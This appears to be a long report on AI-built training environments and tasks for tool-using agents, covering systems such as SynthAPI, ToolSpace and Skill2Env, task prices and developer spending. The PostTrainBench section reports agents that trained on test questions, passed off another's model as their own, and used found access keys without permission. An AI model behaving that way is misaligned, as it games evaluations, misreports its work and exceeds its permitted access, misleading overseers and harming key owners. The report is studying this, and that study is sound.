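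Moonshot's researchers defined what counts as dividing work well. The orchestrator's reward combines the result of the task with bonuses for working in parallel and for finishing subtasks. The first bonus encourages an orchestrator that would otherwise do everything itself to try delegating. The second discourages it from creating pointless subagents just to earn the first. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result. Moonshot also uses a measure called critical steps to distinguish real parallel progress from padding.

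*ParaAgent* (2026) keeps its bonus for good plans but multiplies it by the final answer's reward, which is limited to between 0 and 1. This prevents the model from making up for a wrong answer with a good plan. A plan that scores 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.8 if the answer gets full marks, 0.4 if it gets half marks and nothing if it is wrong.

In both systems, the AI decided how to divide each task, and people set the bonuses and the reward for the result. The evidence that learned division improves the work is still weak. Moonshot reported its own figures, and according to the survey, outsiders can't reproduce them because the company hasn't published the full training details. Using many subagents doesn't show that the task needed them.

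### Targets, checkers and criteria in an office

In Self-Guided Self-Play, people supplied the unsolved targets, the proof checker and the Guide's criteria. Office work would need equivalents of all three.

Targets are the easiest to find. A company can collect requests that a model got wrong and an employee later completed, if somebody noticed the mistake. These requests are also better evidence of useful work than a list of competition problems.

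Spreadsheet tasks have no full equivalent of Lean's proof checker. Once the proposer has stated a theorem in Lean, the checker can determine without error whether a proof is valid. For a spreadsheet task, the proposer has to write the records and the instruction and also provide a correct result. For some tasks this is possible. For example, a program could choose the net revenue for each region first and then generate sales and returns that add up to it, so the correct totals would be known before the solver starts. But these totals can be used to check only the arithmetic, not a written explanation of the figures.

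Bailey and colleagues point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their answers imperfectly, so a perfect checker may not be necessary. But the results with a leaking gate suggest caution about how imperfect the checker can be.

Offices don't usually have written criteria like the Guide's, but experienced employees could produce them the same way, by reading invented requests and noting what is wrong with them. They might find that the proposer keeps adding exceptions that no customer contract contains. Such flaws may be harder to spot than a conclusion with a dozen alternatives. The criteria would also have to change as the solver improves. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems even in mathematics.

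A company could avoid writing criteria by using Sundaram and colleagues' method. It would need perhaps 64 past reports that the model can't yet produce and whose figures an employee has confirmed. It would then reward the proposer when practice on its tasks improved the model's results on those reports. This is feasible for revenue tables, though it would take many short training runs. For recommendations or negotiations, a past document shows what somebody wrote but not whether another version would have worked better, so people would have to judge the solver's work after every round of practice.

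## Experiments with work environments built by AI

A company has a limited number of past reports to train a model on, and some contain unnoticed errors. A language model can avoid both problems by building a simulated workplace. It writes the apps, fills them with invented customers and orders, and sets tasks in them. Because the model wrote every record, a program can check each result against those records.

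### One shopping task

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) describe SynthAPI, a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro builds work environments without internet access. For a shopping app, Gemini first lists what a user can do, such as returning an item or applying a promotional code. It then defines the data the app needs, including products, stock, addresses and orders. Finally, it writes the functions that search or change that data. The policy uses these functions as its tools, and the system logs every change they make.

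Each task has four parts:

- an instruction, usually one or two sentences long
- a grader, which inspects the database and returns pass or fail
- a starting database
- a reference solution, which is a short program that carries out the instruction with the same tools.

Szot and colleagues' example is "buy a red mug". The starting database needs at least a red mug and the user's account details. The builder then adds distractors, such as other products and old orders, so that the policy has to search. A filter runs the grader twice and keeps the task only if

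$$v(\text{Db}^0)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad v(\text{Exec}(\pi^*,\text{Db}^0))=1.$$

Here $v$ is the grader, $\text{Db}^0$ is the starting database and $\pi^*$ is the reference solution. The grader must return fail on the starting database and pass after the reference solution has run.

If one distractor is last month's order for a red mug, a grader that only checks for a red mug order would pass before the agent does anything, so the first condition rules out the task. If the only red mug is out of stock and the app blocks the order, the reference solution fails, so the second condition rules out the task.

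Some errors still get through because the same model writes the instruction, the grader and the solution. If the instruction asks for the cheapest red mug but the grader accepts any red mug, the task passes the filter, and a policy that buys the most expensive one earns full reward. The reference solution can also read the whole database, while the policy has to find the mug's product number with the search tools. The filter therefore shows only that the task can be solved with full access to the database.

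### Variety or volume

Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks and 64 apps with 10,472 tool functions. Every task has a pass-or-fail grader, so the environments would suit reinforcement learning. But running it on hundreds of task mixtures would have taken too much compute, so they used supervised fine-tuning instead. Another model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times. They kept its first successful attempt at each task and dropped the tasks it failed all four times. They trained 849 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to imitate these attempts on different selections of tasks.

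The best selection depended on the task budget. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 64 to 512 tasks worked best when they came from only eight apps. With 4,096 tasks or more, spreading them over all 64 apps was clearly better. Above 4,096 tasks, reusing each instruction with four different starting databases also worked better than writing new instructions. More distractors also helped, mainly at large budgets.

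They summarised these results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the training data:

$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A\log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0+b_T\log_2 T\big)^{\nu}.$$

$A$ is the number of apps, $S$ the number of starting databases per instruction, $D$ the number of batches of data in each database and $T$ the number of instructions per app. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each model size. The predicted score $\hat P$ is 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the best result any of the trained models achieved. The first factor is a ceiling on performance, and the second is the share of that ceiling the model reaches.

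The published constants for the 9-billion-parameter model give different results for two plans with 32,768 tasks each. The first plan has 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per app and two batches of data. Its ceiling is 0.76 and its prediction is 0.75, so writing more instructions for those apps would be nearly useless. The second plan has 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per app and four batches of data. Its ceiling is 0.89 and its prediction is 0.83.

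To test the formula, Szot and colleagues fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most computation, then used it to predict those runs. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. The formula assumes that doubling the number of apps, databases or distractors has the same effect, which is convenient but unlikely to be exactly true. The score it predicts also comes from only two tests, one of which consists of additional apps that SynthAPI built. The advantage of more apps at larger budgets also appeared in a dataset from another system with 50 apps.

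The trained models also improved on three tests that SynthAPI did not generate. AppWorld simulates everyday phone and computer apps, ASTRA-Bench tests personal assistants, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. ASTRA-Bench is not fully independent, because two of Szot's co-authors also helped to create it. These are the success rates of the 9-billion-parameter model:

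| Test | Untrained | 32,768 tasks, more instructions | 32,768 tasks, more variety | All tasks, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder part | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 39.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 53.6 |

The more varied selection did better at every model size, though its advantage was only 1.2 to 3.9 points on the two tests not used to fit the formula. The large gains on AppWorld may be partly due to the harness. Szot and colleagues based their action format on AppWorld's and tested all models in the harness they had used for training, so the trained models had already practised with that harness.

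The AI designed the apps, their data and tools, the tasks, the graders and the reference solutions. People chose the eight app categories: shopping, music, productivity, finance, fitness, messaging, utilities and social. They also wrote the prompts and the filter, and decided which task selections to compare.

### Reinforcement learning in built environments

Developers already use AI-built environments for reinforcement learning. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a large open model, an agent built 1,827 synthetic environments with their tools, then wrote tasks and solutions for them. Another agent, based on the model itself, set up tens of thousands of software environments from bug reports and fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The AI decided what the synthetic environments contained, but the software tasks came from bugs that people had already reported and fixed. DeepSeek's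 researchers designed both procedures and combined the results with search tasks.

*Agent World Model* (2026) has much the same structure as SynthAPI. A database defines the possible states of the environment, an interface defines the actions and their effects, and task-specific checks supply the reward. *EnvScaler* (2026) also writes environments as programs. The stated reason is that a language model merely imitating an app's replies can contradict itself, for instance by offering a mug it has already sold. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), EnvScaler first builds a skeleton of each environment, then adds starting states, tasks and rule-based checks. In both systems, AI fills in the environments and tasks within a structure that people determine.

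An outside group later measured how much a model gains from reinforcement learning in EnvScaler's environments. In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,550 tasks from 51 of these environments. They ran 200 updates, each using 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task, or 102,400 rollouts in total. With tasks picked at random, the model's score rose from 28.9 to 33.9 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and from 41.4 to 47.3 on τ-Bench, a test of customer service. It fell from 58.7 to 55.3 on a third test, but that test appears to have only about 50 tasks, so the drop could be due to chance.

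Yang and colleagues then replaced random selection with a scheduler. It gives half of each batch to tasks on which it expects rewards to differ between rollouts, and half to environments that have been underused in training so far. After 40 updates, the model averaged 48.8 over the three tests, higher than it reached at any point in 120 updates with random selection. The scheduler also excludes tasks whose reward it traces to suspicious actions, so some of the AI-written graders were probably faulty. A language model described each task's structure, and the scheduler set the task's priority from the record of rollouts. People wrote the scheduling rule and chose the pool of environments.

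### Starting from tools that exist

An AI-built app may have tools unlike those in any office. To avoid this, *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with over 200,000 recorded runs of agents that used tools such as Gmail and Google Sheets. Fixed rules link two consecutive tool calls if the second uses a value from the first, acts on the same object, or succeeds after the first fails. A program groups the linked tools into 804 environments, and an agent creates databases only for those in which a tool can change something.

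The system builds the solution before the task. A program follows the links from tool to tool, carries out each step and undoes any that fail. Kimi K3, a large open model, then writes a request that the finished chain of steps would satisfy, without naming the tools or their order. It also writes checks on the final state, some intermediate states and the output. The system keeps the task only if the same chain passes every check when run again from the start.

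Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to imitate 34,376 successful attempts by Kimi K3. This raised its average score on seven tests of tool use from 23.0 to 41.0. They then used reinforcement learning on 653 tasks that the model solved once or twice in 16 attempts, which raised the average to 43.2. Just over half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one banking test, while scores for workflow automation and job-style tasks did not change. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed little to the total improvement, but this is not a fair comparison of the two methods because imitation had about 50 times as many tasks.

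In one of their comparisons, the score for workflow automation fell from 45.8 to 37.8 when a language model, rather than the fixed rules, decided which tools belong together. Records of tool use evidently contain information that the model's judgments lack. However, one of the large collections paired real tools with requests that AI had invented, so the records are only partly authentic.

In ToolSpace, the AI wrote the requests, the checks and the example solutions. People chose the record sources, the rules for linking tools, the chain lengths and the difficulty range for reinforcement learning.

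### Letting diagnosis choose the next task

In the grid puzzle experiments in *From Trainee to Trainer*, a model read a breakdown of its own mistakes before planning more training. Two systems do something similar for tool use. *Agent-World* (2026) gives most of the work to one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which finds material for environments, writes the tasks and graders, and runs attempts at the tasks to identify how agents fail. Agents first learn by imitating 40,000 attempts, generated by the same kind of procedure with a different model. People choose the models, the procedure and the 23 tests, while the AI decides which failures matter.

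In *Skill2Env*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people share for agents to use, for example to process documents. They downloaded more than 47,000 and kept about 3,000 that were useful and could run. Kimi K3 turned these into 2,963 tasks with weighted lists of criteria. Programs check some criteria and another language model judges the rest.

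A fixed solver attempts each task. If it scores above 0.7 out of 1, Kimi K3 identifies the parts the solver found easy and makes the task harder. For a reconciliation task, Kimi K3 could spread the evidence over more files or add a conflicting record. On 500 tasks that went through two rounds of revision, a separate model's rate of perfect scores fell from 48% to 25% after the first round and to 15% after the second.

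Harder tasks were somewhat better for training. Xu and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model as Dong and colleagues on 500 successful attempts from each stage. The model's average over seven tests was 36.6 before training, 40.6 after training on the original tasks, 42.5 with tasks from the first round and 42.9 with tasks from the second. The original tasks were enough for nearly two-thirds of the gain reached with the second-round tasks, and the second round added only 0.4 points over the first. Training on 1,500 attempts raised the average to 45.0.

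All this training consisted of imitating a stronger model, which scored 54.4. The AI designed the tasks and decided how to make them harder. People chose the library of skills, the five general abilities that the tasks had to exercise, an initial list of 100 kinds of difficulty and the threshold of 0.7.

Both projects trained the same starting model, and the tests that improved most were those closest to the raw material people had chosen. With about 2,150 examples from ToolSpace, which started from tool records, the model reached 25.2 on AutomationBench, a test of workflows across several apps, and 32.4 on SkillsBench, a test of using skills. With 1,500 examples from Skill2Env, which started from skills, it reached 17.7 on AutomationBench and 46.9 on SkillsBench.

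The next table compares the main systems. The groups used different tests and models, so their gains don't show which method is best.

| System | What AI built | Grader | Training | Gain | Remaining human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAPI | 64 apps, 458,752 tasks | Program that checks the database | Imitation | AppWorld 26.4 to 77.0 (9B) | App categories, prompts, filter |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,827 general environments | Task-specific, with a generated solution | Reinforcement learning | Part of a larger training mix | Procedure, mix with code and search |
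| Agent World Model | Databases, tools and tasks | Task-specific checks | Reinforcement learning | BFCL 41.3 to 42.3 (8B) | Structure of each environment |
| EnvScaler | Pool of 51 environments and 2,550 tasks for reinforcement learning | Rule-based checks | Imitation and reinforcement learning | BFCL 41.3 to 51.9 (8B) | Two-stage design, form of the checks |
| Agent-World | Environments, tasks and diagnoses | Programs and written criteria | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | BFCL V4 42.8 to 49.0 (8B) | Models, procedure, tests |
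| ToolSpace | Tasks in 804 environments | Checks on states and output | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Seven tests, 23.0 to 41.0 to 43.2 (35B) | Tool records, linking rules, difficulty range |
| Skill2Env | 2,963 tasks | Programs and an AI judge | Imitation | Seven tests, 36.6 to 45.0 (35B) | Skill library, five abilities, threshold |

### Environments that run but teach the wrong thing

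*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used AI to build environments cheaply, at an average of $4.12 each, though these were games and puzzles, not workplaces. Of 100 themes, 65 produced environments that passed all the checks. One check compared two language models and discarded an environment if the weaker model consistently earned more reward, because that environment's rewards probably had little to do with skill. The AI wrote the environments and their validators, while people set the three stages of checking and selected 36 environments for the final collection.

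Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *WEFT*, point out that when a policy fails because a tool is broken, the task is impossible or the grader is wrong, training discourages good actions. In their system, one agent reads the records of each failure and decides whether the policy or the environment was at fault. Another repairs the faulty part, and new rollouts test the repair.

Three rounds of repair lowered the rate of tool errors in the selected training examples by 45.5%, with the same tasks and number of rollouts. Scores on three outside tests rose by 3.7 to 5.3 points, about as much as random selection gained on two of its tests in EnvScaler's environments. The AI identified what had caused the errors and made the repairs, but people decided which parts it could change and which tests a repair had to pass.

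### Giving an agent the whole training job

An agent can also plan and carry out a training run itself, instead of building environments for someone else's. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well agents do post-training, which turns a model that has only learned to predict text into a useful assistant. An agent has ten hours on one high-end graphics processor to raise a small model's score on a particular test. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), people supply the starting model, the target test, the means of evaluation and the computing budget. The agent finds data, chooses a training method, runs it and tries again.

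In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the versions trained by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. Agents have since improved. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results for one of the starting models, Qwen3-4B-Base. The untrained model averaged 4.5, the version trained by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5, and the developer's version averaged 44.8. These figures cover only one starting model, so the difference between them and the earlier averages doesn't measure progress.

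The results behind the average differ greatly by kind of work. On function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5 and the developer's 84.0. On ArenaHard, which consists of open-ended user requests, GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 13.6 and the developer's 49.2. A likely reason is that function calling has a fixed format and exact answers, so an agent can quickly tell whether training worked. The agent also has the advantage of training for one test at a time, while the developer's version has to do well at everything at once, but the agent has only ten hours.

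Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that someone else had already trained and submitting it as their own. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. The first two tricks raise the score without any useful training. An agent that controls the training must therefore be evaluated on a final test it cannot access, and someone has to check where its model came from.

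### How much the gains say about paid work

Better function calling does not necessarily mean better work. Dong and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models from several of these projects on both:

| Model | Function calling (BFCL V4) | Workflow automation (AutomationBench) | Professional tasks (JobBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 42.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent World Model | 42.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
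| EnvScaler | 47.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Agent-World | 49.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ToolSpace, after reinforcement learning | 67.5 | 34.3 | 15.5 |

EnvScaler improved function calling by about 5 points and Agent-World by about 6, but scores on job-like tasks stayed near zero. The group that ran these tests had its own system to promote, and models this small may be unable to do such work without much more training. But the larger ToolSpace model shows a similar gap, scoring 74.8 on function calling, 40.0 on professional tasks and 2.5 on a test of legal work.

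Test conditions can also affect scores more than training does. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 28.9 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks in Yang and colleagues' experiment and 41.3 in Szot and colleagues' comparison. That 12-point difference is larger than any gain Yang and colleagues obtained on those tasks. Claims about a trained model are more convincing when they hold in several harnesses. Skill2Env raised scores on a test of command-line work by 11 to 17 points in all four harnesses that Xu and colleagues tried.

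The practice workplaces also leave out a large part of office work. SynthAPI's instructions are unambiguous by design, and each task uses a single app. Szot and colleagues mention two other limitations: there is no user to ask, and the tasks lack long email chains and documents. If a model built an accounting app for the revenue report, it would define the code for returned goods and write the grader to match. In a real company, an employee may be the only one who knows what the code means, and the policy would do best to ask that person.

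Some developers reduce this problem by basing environments on material from people at work. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering, learns from environments based on semiconductor work scenarios that experts have reviewed. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek collects its employees' reports of the model's failures and uses AI to turn them into new environments, so employees in effect choose what the model practises. Several agents attempt each coding task, and another checks the environment and the attempts for errors and ways to exploit the grader.

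None of these studies measured whether anyone saved time or money, but a rough calculation shows how a benchmark score might translate into time saved. Suppose a task takes an employee 30 minutes, checking the model's version takes 10, and the employee does the task from scratch whenever the model has failed. The 35-billion-parameter ToolSpace model started with a success rate of 8.2% on AutomationBench. At that rate, the average is 37.5 minutes per task, so using the model wastes time. At 45.8%, its score after training, the average is about 26 minutes. The model saves time only if its success rate is above one in three. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to two in three, and even the trained model would waste time.

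## What developers buy, build and report

AI can now build hundreds of thousands of practice tasks, yet developers still pay people large and growing sums to write them. Most of the evidence on this trade comes from interviews, financial documents and the companies' own statements, so it is rougher than the experimental results. But it covers the frontier developers, who publish little about how they train their models.

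### What a task costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine of them in writing. The group included people at frontier developers, smaller AI laboratories and start-ups that sell environments. The sample is small and anonymous, and some of those who quoted prices for environments also sell them.

Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. Developers pay separately for replicas of applications in which the policy can practise. One interviewee had seen figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a program such as Slack, the workplace chat service. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website. It adds that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies and that developers reuse them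 for later models. If a replica supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each task at the lower price and $1,500 at the higher.

Two founders told Barber and Denain that developers pay four to five times as much for material the seller may not offer to anyone else. Part of the spending therefore pays for exclusivity rather than for the work of producing the material.

Prices in China look similar. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article based on conversations with people in the trade, gives 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of how somebody used an application, and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a work record that includes every step. The comparison is loose because these prices are for recordings rather than tasks with graders.

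Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts easy enough to hire, but checking their work was the bottleneck as the number of tasks grew. One researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just using language models. Another complained that everyone has AI write copies of websites, and that the copies are full of bugs and useless for training.

The worry about contractors was justified, because human data doesn't always reflect human judgement, or good judgement. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained documents about projects for OpenAI that can involve more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors to use AI. They also forbid reviewers to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Contractors told Cox that people are fired all the time for using AI. One person who had worked for several AI companies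 admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

### How much developers spend, and on what

Total spending is harder to establish than prices. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated investor analysis, estimates that the company actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and forecasts that developers' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic spent $50 million a year, a fivefold increase would bring that to $250 million, only a quarter of $1 billion.

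The most reliable figures are for Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to prepare training material. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) takes them from press reports on a financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million over the six months. That money also pays for rating answers and testing models, so only some of it goes to reinforcement-learning tasks.

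EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but again there is no separate estimate for environments.

All these sums are small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. A developer spending that much can afford human work even if it improves training only slightly.

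Developers have also been doing substantially more of the work themselves recently, one founder told Barber and Denain. This avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps training priorities confidential. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building its own human data team, and xAI has hired tutors for its models since the company launched. Anthropic instead buys from more than a dozen environment companies, probably to push prices down. 硅星人 describes similar differences in China. Moonshot rarely buys from outside, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their purchases in 2026. An unnamed source there claims that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data.

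Developers that build training tasks in-house may not use AI to write them, and no developer seems to have published the share of its tasks that AI writes. That share is probably highest in software. Kourabi and Patel expect developers to use something like SWE-rebench, a public pipeline that turns the history of open-source projects into tasks. It started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed. A language model decided how to set up each project and wrote the installation instructions. A program then checked that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. Fewer than one in twenty of the changes, 21,336, became tasks that passed all the filters. People had written the code, the fixes and the tests, and they also chose the filters.

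Graders for office work depend more on people. Kourabi and Patel write that people still wrote most scoring rubrics in January 2026, although some companies were trying to have models do it. By November, according to 硅星人, a single task could have 40 or 50 criteria, and some had more than a hundred. 硅星人 also reports that a developer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by changing their form. Two-thirds of the final collection would then be variants of purchased items, and it would be misleading to call the collection either human-made or AI-made.

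Vendors can't rely on this demand to last. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* argues that an environment loses value as models improve, until a developer might as well have a frontier model make it instead of buying it. 硅星人 reports that buyers have begun to train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether the data help, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data are a mess.

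### The case for thousands of environments

Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering environments for AI developers, has made the most explicit case for buying far more such environments. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare today's reinforcement learning with language modelling before GPT-3, when researchers adapted each model to one narrow task. GPT-3, trained on a huge range of text, could handle new tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expect the same from reinforcement learning once developers train across thousands of varied environments instead of a few.

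Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of the amount needed on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, these would take a person about six years of uninterrupted work. To use as much computation for reinforcement learning as they use for pretraining, frontier developers would need about 1,000 times more than R1's reinforcement learning used. With the same number of attempts per problem, the tasks would amount to about 6,000 years of work, which Barnett and colleagues round up to the nearest order of magnitude, 10,000 years.

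They don't say what this would cost, but the interview prices allow a rough estimate. Ten thousand years without a break is 87.6 million hours, or about 11 million tasks that each take a person eight hours. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the total would be $2.2 billion to $22 billion. Writing that many tasks by hand could cost as much as a year of OpenAI's research computing.

Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model rebuilds existing software. Each task consists of a detailed specification and the original program, for example a command-line tool that encrypts files. The model writes its own version, and the grader runs both versions on the same inputs. The attempt succeeds if they behave identically. The original program serves as the answer key, so nobody has to prepare one, and there is plenty of existing software to use. The tasks can also be very long, which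 forces the model to notice and fix its earlier mistakes.

They acknowledge that good tests still take a lot of engineering work and that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that this kind of training would teach high-level management or planning outside software. A policy could learn to reproduce a spreadsheet program perfectly without learning which revenue table a sales director needs. They published replication training as a proposal, with no experiment. The AI would decide how to build the copy, but people would still choose which software to copy and what counts as identical behaviour.

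### A $2,400 task and a $200 task

Two months later the same three people argued for spending much more on each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the computation that a developer spends on one task over its lifetime:

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400.$$

A rollout of 500,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for the output of its model Grok 4. Each training run uses 64 rollouts per task, which cost $480. Developers reuse the task in five runs, bringing the total to $2,400. The argument is that when a developer spends that much on training with a task, it makes little sense to save money by buying a bad task for $100.

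The result depends heavily on the first two numbers. Erdil and colleagues had seen rollouts of about 100,000 tokens in 2025 and assumed they would grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, the total is about $500. They use the customer price because a developer could otherwise sell the same computing capacity, but a developer with idle processors gives up less revenue. At $1 per rollout, 320 rollouts would cost $320.

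Even if the $2,400 is right, it doesn't follow that developers should pay for expensive tasks. Suppose half of the $200 tasks are usable and nine in ten of the $2,000 tasks are. Suppose also that a model can write a task for $5, and that half of these are usable too. The shares are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. The last column assumes that the developer first tries each task in eight rollouts, which cost $60, and throws out every unusable one before the main training:

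| Task | Usable share | Total cost per usable task, no screening | Total cost per usable task, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, $200 | 50% | $5,200 | $2,920 |
| Person, $2,000 | 90% | $4,889 | $4,689 |
| AI, $5 | 50% | $4,810 | $2,530 |

The expensive human task beats the cheap one without screening, as Erdil and colleagues say it should, but it costs the most by far once tasks are screened. Paying more for a task is therefore easiest to justify when it prevents flaws that a cheap trial would miss. Eight rollouts will expose a replica that crashes or a task that the policy always solves, but not a grader that accepts a revenue report with the returns added instead of subtracted. Training on a task with that flaw does more harm than wasting $2,400.

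Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would probably soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. A few months later, interviewees gave a mostly lower range of $200 to $2,000. Mechanize also had an obvious stake in the prediction. Both essays end by inviting engineers to build environments for the company, although the first praises abundant tasks and the second warns against cheap ones.

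### Who decides what work is worth learning

Someone has to decide which kinds of work matter before buying training tasks, and developers seem to begin with large, well-paid fields. 硅星人 describes OpenAI and Anthropic working through finance, law, cybersecurity and science roughly in order of economic value. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, similarly starts from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and covers 44 occupations within them.

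According to Kourabi and Patel, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the test's more than 1,000 tasks, such as preparing a tax return for a fictitious person. Other experts then choose between a model's result and a professional's. The best model in January 2026 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons. The tasks come with a clear request and the necessary documents, so the test doesn't cover working out what to ask for.

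An industry's share of GDP is also a crude guide to which tasks matter. Nearly every industry needs revenue reports, but a list of industries doesn't show that. The Remote Labor Index, another test of AI agents, takes its tasks from freelance projects, so there is better evidence that somebody was willing to pay for the results. But it leaves out work that firms do in-house, including most reports that depend on confidential sales records.

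Anthropic's Economic Index is based on what people ask its model Claude to do. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting each task by its importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. Claude did well on large parts of some jobs, such as data entry, and its success rate fell as tasks got longer. But people tend to use a model for what it already does well. Anthropic finds that they use Claude mostly for a limited set of tasks, many of them in coding. A developer who trained only on popular requests would learn little about the tasks users had given up on delegating.

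Real documents fill part of that gap. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*, a Greek summary of reporting by Wired, OpenAI and the data company Handshake have asked contractors to upload actual files from past and current jobs, such as spreadsheets and presentations, with confidential details removed. An intellectual-property lawyer warned that this leaves contractors to judge what is confidential. Data companies also buy the emails and business records of bankrupt firms, and 硅星人 mentions one that only wants records from firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. Such records can show how the parts of a business fit together, and may include emails that explain details such as the code for returned goods.

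Records alone are a poor basis for grading, however. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho argues that even a good example of human work doesn't reveal whether a different approach would have worked. If last year's report grouped sales by region, it doesn't show whether the director would have preferred them by product. Ho left OpenAI to sell datasets, so he benefits if developers accept this argument, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people had to supply the measure of success.

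Customers also influence the choice. Anthropic sends engineers into financial firms to study their work and install its systems, according to 硅星人. Some companies that make coding assistants train their own models on what users do with the product. At OpenAI, hundreds of contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, Cox reports. In each case, AI may sort or summarise the material, and people decide how the developer should respond.

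None of these accounts describes an AI system choosing which kind of paid work a frontier model should learn next. The closest is an Anthropic measurement, summarised by gentic.news, of how often the best model chose a better next step than the human in research sessions. It did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is different from choosing the goal of the research, however, and the same summary lists deciding which problems matter as something people still do better.

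### How much of the research AI does

Two developers have published measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic's is the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

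Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Claude counts as leading a piece of work even when an employee chose the subject, such as when an employee asks it to build 500 spreadsheet tasks with graders and looks over the result.

Anthropic made these measurements itself from Slack messages and other internal records, which could omit a conversation in which people worked out the difficult part. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Until those evaluators have checked the index, the direction of the change is more credible than the exact percentage.

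OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

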